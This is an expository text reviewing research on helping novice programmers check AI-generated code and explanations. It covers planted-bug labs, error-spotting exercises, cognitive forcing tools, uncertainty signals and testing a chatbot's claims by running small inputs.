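Giving students a hint instead of the fix doesn't make them check the hint. Suppose an assistant gives the student with the faulty duplicate-finding loop the hint "Check where the outer loop stops", but the bug is elsewhere. A student who trusts the assistant will change the loop's end condition as readily as they would have pasted in a wrong line of code. When the program still fails, the student can't tell whether the hint was wrong or they misunderstood it.

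Guardrails can keep students practicing, but they do little to stop them from acting on wrong help, which the Florida students usually did. Researchers have tried other ways to get novices to check the AI's help more carefully.

### Planting bugs in correct code

Students have little reason to read AI-written code closely if it is nearly always right. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, tried to supply a reason by adding a small bug whenever the model got the program right. The study covered 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland, who used the system in a week-long take-home lab in 2025. They described tasks in plain English, such as counting the negative numbers in an array, and GPT-4o mini wrote the code. The system worked as follows:

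1. GPT-4o mini writes a program from the student's description.
2. The system runs the program on hidden tests. If it fails, the student sees it unchanged. This is a natural bug.
3. If the program passes, the system sends it back to GPT-4o mini with instructions to write five faulty versions.
4. The system tests these and shows the student the first one that compiles but fails a test. This is a planted bug.
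5. If none of the five qualifies, the student sees the original, correct program. This happened about 7% of the time.

The planted bugs were small. In one, `count++` became `count += 2`, so the program counted every negative number twice. In another, a function that should return the position of the last zero returned the position after it.

Students could edit the code or send a new prompt, but every new program went through the same steps. Nearly everyone therefore had to edit something to finish. The researchers analyzed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task, and about 90% ended with a working program. The table shows what students did after receiving faulty code, both at the start of a session and across all their turns:

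| Measure | Natural bug, first turn | Planted bug, first turn | Natural bug, all turns | Planted bug, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| Sent a new prompt first | 52% | 31% | 61% | 48% |
| Succeeded after editing | 63% | 92% | 54% | 88% |
| Succeeded after a new prompt | 43% | 88% | 32% | 87% |
| Succeeded overall | 51% | 90% | 38% | 85% |

Students were more likely to edit the code when the bug was planted than when it was natural, and more likely to succeed when they did. Their first-turn edits were also smaller, with a median of four characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones. Of the five tasks, the increase in editing was statistically significant on the two that most students attempted but not on two others. The fifth had too little data to test.

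For success rates after a new prompt, the researchers judged the new program before the system planted a bug in it. The 88% therefore means that GPT-4o mini usually wrote another correct program, which the student usually never saw, so it is a poor measure of how well the student did. Success after editing means that the student got a working program, after any number of runs, before the next prompt.

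The higher rates for planted bugs don't show that planting made students better at debugging. A planted bug appeared only when the student's description had already produced a correct program, and it usually changed one small thing. A natural bug could mean the student had described the wrong task. Pădurean and colleagues make the same point and don't attribute the difference to where the bug came from.

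The study also couldn't show whether students became better at noticing errors that nobody had flagged. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests showed them that the program was wrong, so they only had to find and repair the fault. A student who asks a chatbot about an error at home gets no such warning. The study had no group working without planted bugs and no later test, so it is evidence only that students practiced repair.

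Students did value the practice. When asked about its benefits, they most often mentioned understanding code and debugging. Just over half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix. One student compared the exercise to chess puzzles, which train players to spot tactics in real games.

The lab may also have taught some students to distrust AI too much. By the study's counts, about 93% of the programs they saw were faulty, although 53% had passed the tests before the system altered them. Students need to distinguish good code from bad to calibrate their trust, and the lab gave them little practice at accepting correct code. A course could include more correct programs and ask students to decide which ones need repair.

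The tool's design also matters. In the previous year's version, students could not edit the code. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* that when the generated code was wrong, students concentrated on clarifying their request and rereading the task, and paid less attention to tracing the code or examining the tests. That is sensible when all they can do is write another prompt, but it gives them little practice in checking.

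### Exercises in finding errors

Teachers can also make finding errors a separate exercise. *Spotting AI Missteps* (Smith, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a two-page paper, describes a CS1 activity in which students looked for errors made by a language model.

Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2025), in *BugSpotter*, asked students to prove that a program was wrong. Their tool has a language model write faulty programs, checks that each one really fails a test, and shows one to the student. The core of one example, a C function that should add up the positive numbers in an array, looks like this:

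```c
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
    if (values[i] < 0)
        sum += values[i];
return sum;
```

The student has to supply an input that exposes the bug, the output the faulty program will give, and the output a correct program would give. For the input 1, −2 and 3, the faulty program gives −2 and a correct one gives 4. To get both outputs right, the student has to understand the task and work out what the code does.

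In a trial in Auckland's C course, 741 students did about as well on exercises written by the models as on ones written by an instructor. This shows that a model can supply suitable exercises with little effort, but the study did not test whether doing the exercises improved debugging.

*HypoCompass* asks students to commit to an explanation of a bug. In this tool, presented in *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the student plays a teaching assistant and a language model plays beginners who need help. The student first writes a set of tests for a programming problem, then receives faulty programs from the simulated beginners, one at a time. For each program, the student chooses or writes a test that exposes the fault and picks an explanation from a list.

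The wrong explanations on the list describe bugs that behave much like the real one, so a vague idea of the problem isn't enough to pick the right one. If the student picks the right explanation, the simulated beginner fixes the bug and shows the changed lines. If not, it says it is confused and points to a test result that the explanation doesn't fit.

Nineteen novices took a debugging test, used the tool on two problems and took a second test, within about an hour. Their scores rose by 11.7% and their completion time fell by 13.6%, and both changes were statistically significant. Scores rose more on questions about explaining bugs (15.8%) than on those about choosing tests (6.1%). The novices also rated the tool as less frustrating than their usual way of learning to debug.

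But there was no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking the first test, which also supplied one of the practice problems.

Ma and colleagues suggest that reversing roles, so that students help a simulated beginner, may teach students that language models make mistakes and help them calibrate their trust, but the study did not measure trust. People checked the material before students saw it, and students knew that every simulated beginner needed help. Students would have a harder time with a chatbot that sounds like an expert, because nothing in the way it writes signals that it may need correcting.

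### Making students think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing tools make users think or commit to an answer before they see or use the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required pause can stop a professional from acting on a first impression. An assistant for programming errors could ask the student which line they suspect before it explains the error. If the explanation then points to a different line, the student has a reason to look again.

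Outside programming, cognitive forcing has reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports that in earlier research, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, compared seven techniques with a baseline in which students simply received AI-written code and an explanation. The participants were 82 students in a data structures course, so they were past CS1. Each used one technique on four tasks and then wrote two similar programs without AI. The techniques included:

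- **Lead-and-Reveal:** students answer a question about what the program should do next, and the tool then shows that line.
- **Trace-and-Predict:** students step through the code and predict the values of its variables.
- **Solve-Code-Puzzle:** students put scrambled lines of code in order.
- **Guided-Write-Over:** students retype the code line by line while reading explanations.
- **Verify-and-Review:** students find and fix three or four errors that the AI has planted.

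On the later programs, the Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58 points and the baseline group averaged 32, but with only ten or eleven students in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in time was clearer, with students spending about 10 minutes with the plain AI code, 15 with Lead-and-Reveal, and more than 17 with the puzzle or the retyping. One student called the retyping "extremely annoying".

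Verify-and-Review is the most similar of these techniques to the Auckland lab, and its study had a comparison group. Students who had to find planted errors rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 in the baseline group. This difference was significant by the usual standard but not by the stricter one the researchers had set for multiple comparisons. Six of the 11 students found the errors confusing. Others complained that the hints turned into corrections, which removed the need to think. Planted errors may therefore suit students who can already read most of the code, provided the hints don't give away the correction.

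The researchers then revised two of the techniques and had 42 students try both of them and the baseline:

| | Plain AI code | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Later score without AI | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Reported mental and physical load | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and later score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

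The differences in score were again not significant, and Lead-and-Reveal fell from first place to last. Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless recommend it, because students' confidence correlated most strongly with their later scores when they had used it. But the correlation was weak (0.26), and the paper doesn't report testing whether it was significantly higher than the other two. Fifteen students were reluctant to use Trace-and-Predict because it took so long.

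Except in Verify-and-Review, the researchers assumed the AI's code was correct, so their experiments are about overreliance in the sense of lost learning. A student who spends 14 minutes working through correct code may understand it better, but this doesn't show that the student would notice if the code were wrong.

LeetCoach is a chat assistant meant to make students think through conversation. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues instructed Gemma 3, an openly available model, to ask leading questions, discuss bugs conceptually and refuse to give complete solutions. In a pilot lasting about 40 minutes, 19 students solved one problem alone, one with LeetCoach and a third alone. The researchers classed nine students as novices because they answered fewer than half of a set of basic questions correctly.

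The novices did only slightly better with LeetCoach than before they had it, but they improved more on the final problem. The abstract calls their gains "substantial", but the results section reports that they were not statistically significant. The study had no control group, so practice could explain the improvement. Students also made slightly more debugging attempts while they had the assistant.

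LeetCoach is also a mild form of forcing. Its instructions tell the model to ask questions, but the student can ignore them and ask something else. In one of the paper's examples, a student reports that a program fails on a list containing a negative number. LeetCoach suggests looking at how the program handles negative numbers, without first asking what the student thinks is wrong.

A larger trial gives reason to doubt that questions are enough. Over two semesters, *To Tell or to Ask* (2026) randomly assigned 178 CS1 students to receive either targeted hints or Socratic ones, which lead a student toward the answer through questions. The Socratic group took more time and more attempts, and repeated more errors. The trial found no evidence of a long-term benefit to make up for this.

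Several companies' chatbots can act as tutors. OpenAI, for example, offers a "study mode" that guides students instead of answering directly, but *Relying on LLMs* (2026) notes that students often avoid the effort by switching back to the standard mode.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A less intrusive approach is to flag the answers that students should check carefully. If the flags were reliable, students could focus their checking on the doubtful answers.

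The simplest warning is for the model to express doubt, for example "I'm not certain, but the error may be in line 12". *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately and others did not. The warning is useful only if the model is more often wrong when it sounds unsure. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" appears with both right and wrong answers, so it can't help a student tell them apart.

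Kim and colleagues' own experiment tested other signals. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, some came with an explanation, and some came with links to sources. The participants weren't doing programming tasks, so the results may not apply to students debugging code.

Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether those were right or wrong, so a fuller explanation may not help novices spot a mistake. Sources worked better because they reduced reliance on incorrect answers. They also increased reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did.

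People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

Students could check an AI's explanations for contradictions when debugging. If an explanation first says that a loop runs ten times and later says that the same loop runs eleven times, at least one statement is wrong. A student can also ask the same question in two separate chats and look more closely if the answers disagree.

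Students can use a link to the language's documentation to check a general rule, such as the order in which Python does arithmetic, but not whether breaking that rule caused the error in their program. They also have to open the link, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely did.

One experiment on uncertainty involved programmers, but not novices. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company faulty code from the 2022 version of Codex. They compared plain code with code that highlighted either the words and symbols Codex had given the lowest probability when generating them or those a programmer would probably need to change.

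Highlighting the words that the model rated unlikely gave programmers no benefit. Those who instead saw highlights on the code they would probably need to edit finished faster and made more targeted changes. A model may assign a low probability to a function name because many names would do, and a high probability to a line that is wrong. In the paper's example, highlighting unlikely words drew attention to a harmless function name, while highlighting probable edits marked a 1 that should have been −1.

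That success is hard to reproduce in a classroom. The researchers predicted the edits by having six other programmers correct each of the same pieces of code and recording their changes, so the highlights were close to an answer key. A course that sets the same exercises every year could collect similar records from past students, but a chatbot answering a question about a new program would have to predict the edits without them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a predictor on large records of how programmers edit AI-written code.

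### Running the code

Programming students can run a suggested fix to see whether it works, and they can often test an explanation by changing one input and looking at the result.

To test an explanation, the student has to work out what the program would do if the explanation were true. The function from *BugSpotter*, for example, adds up the negative numbers when it should add up the positive ones. Suppose a chatbot says, "Your loop stops too early, so it never reaches the last number." The student can run the function on two numbers, 5 and −2. If the explanation were true, −2 could not affect the total. The function returns −2, so the loop must have reached the last number and the explanation is wrong.

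This test takes one line of code and doesn't require the student to know what the real bug is. But if the student had used 0 and 0, the function would have returned 0 whether or not the loop stopped early, and the test would have shown nothing.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct. A chatbot might tell the student who wrote `a + b / 2` for the average of two marks, "Python works from right to left, so it divided first. Write `(a + b) / 2`." The repair is correct and will pass any reasonable test, but the explanation is false. Python divides first because division takes priority over addition, wherever it appears in the line.

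The student can test that explanation separately by swapping the two parts of the original line to get `b / 2 + a`. If Python worked from right to left, it would now add first, and marks of 60 and 80 would give about 1.3. Python still prints 100.0, so the explanation is wrong. Running the repaired line would not have shown this, because its parentheses make Python add first under either rule.

Tests can also miss a fault in the code itself. The original line gives the right average whenever the first mark is 0, so a student who tried 0 and 80 would see 40 and might conclude that nothing was wrong. MacNeil and colleagues note that automated tests sometimes miss logic errors. In *BugSpotter*'s evaluation, 84% of the valid faulty programs that GPT-4o wrote passed at least one of the tests for the problem.

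Even a well-chosen test can only rule explanations out, because a result that agrees with one explanation might also agree with another. Students should therefore look for an input for which the chatbot's explanation and their own best guess predict different outputs.

Novices won't find it easy to test the AI's claims. The Northeastern students often couldn't predict what a short program would output. Testing one claim with two numbers is easier than tracing a whole program, but students still have to understand what the claim implies. They could ask the chatbot to suggest an input, but they should work out the expected output themselves, since the AI often got the expected output wrong in Heickal and Lan's course.
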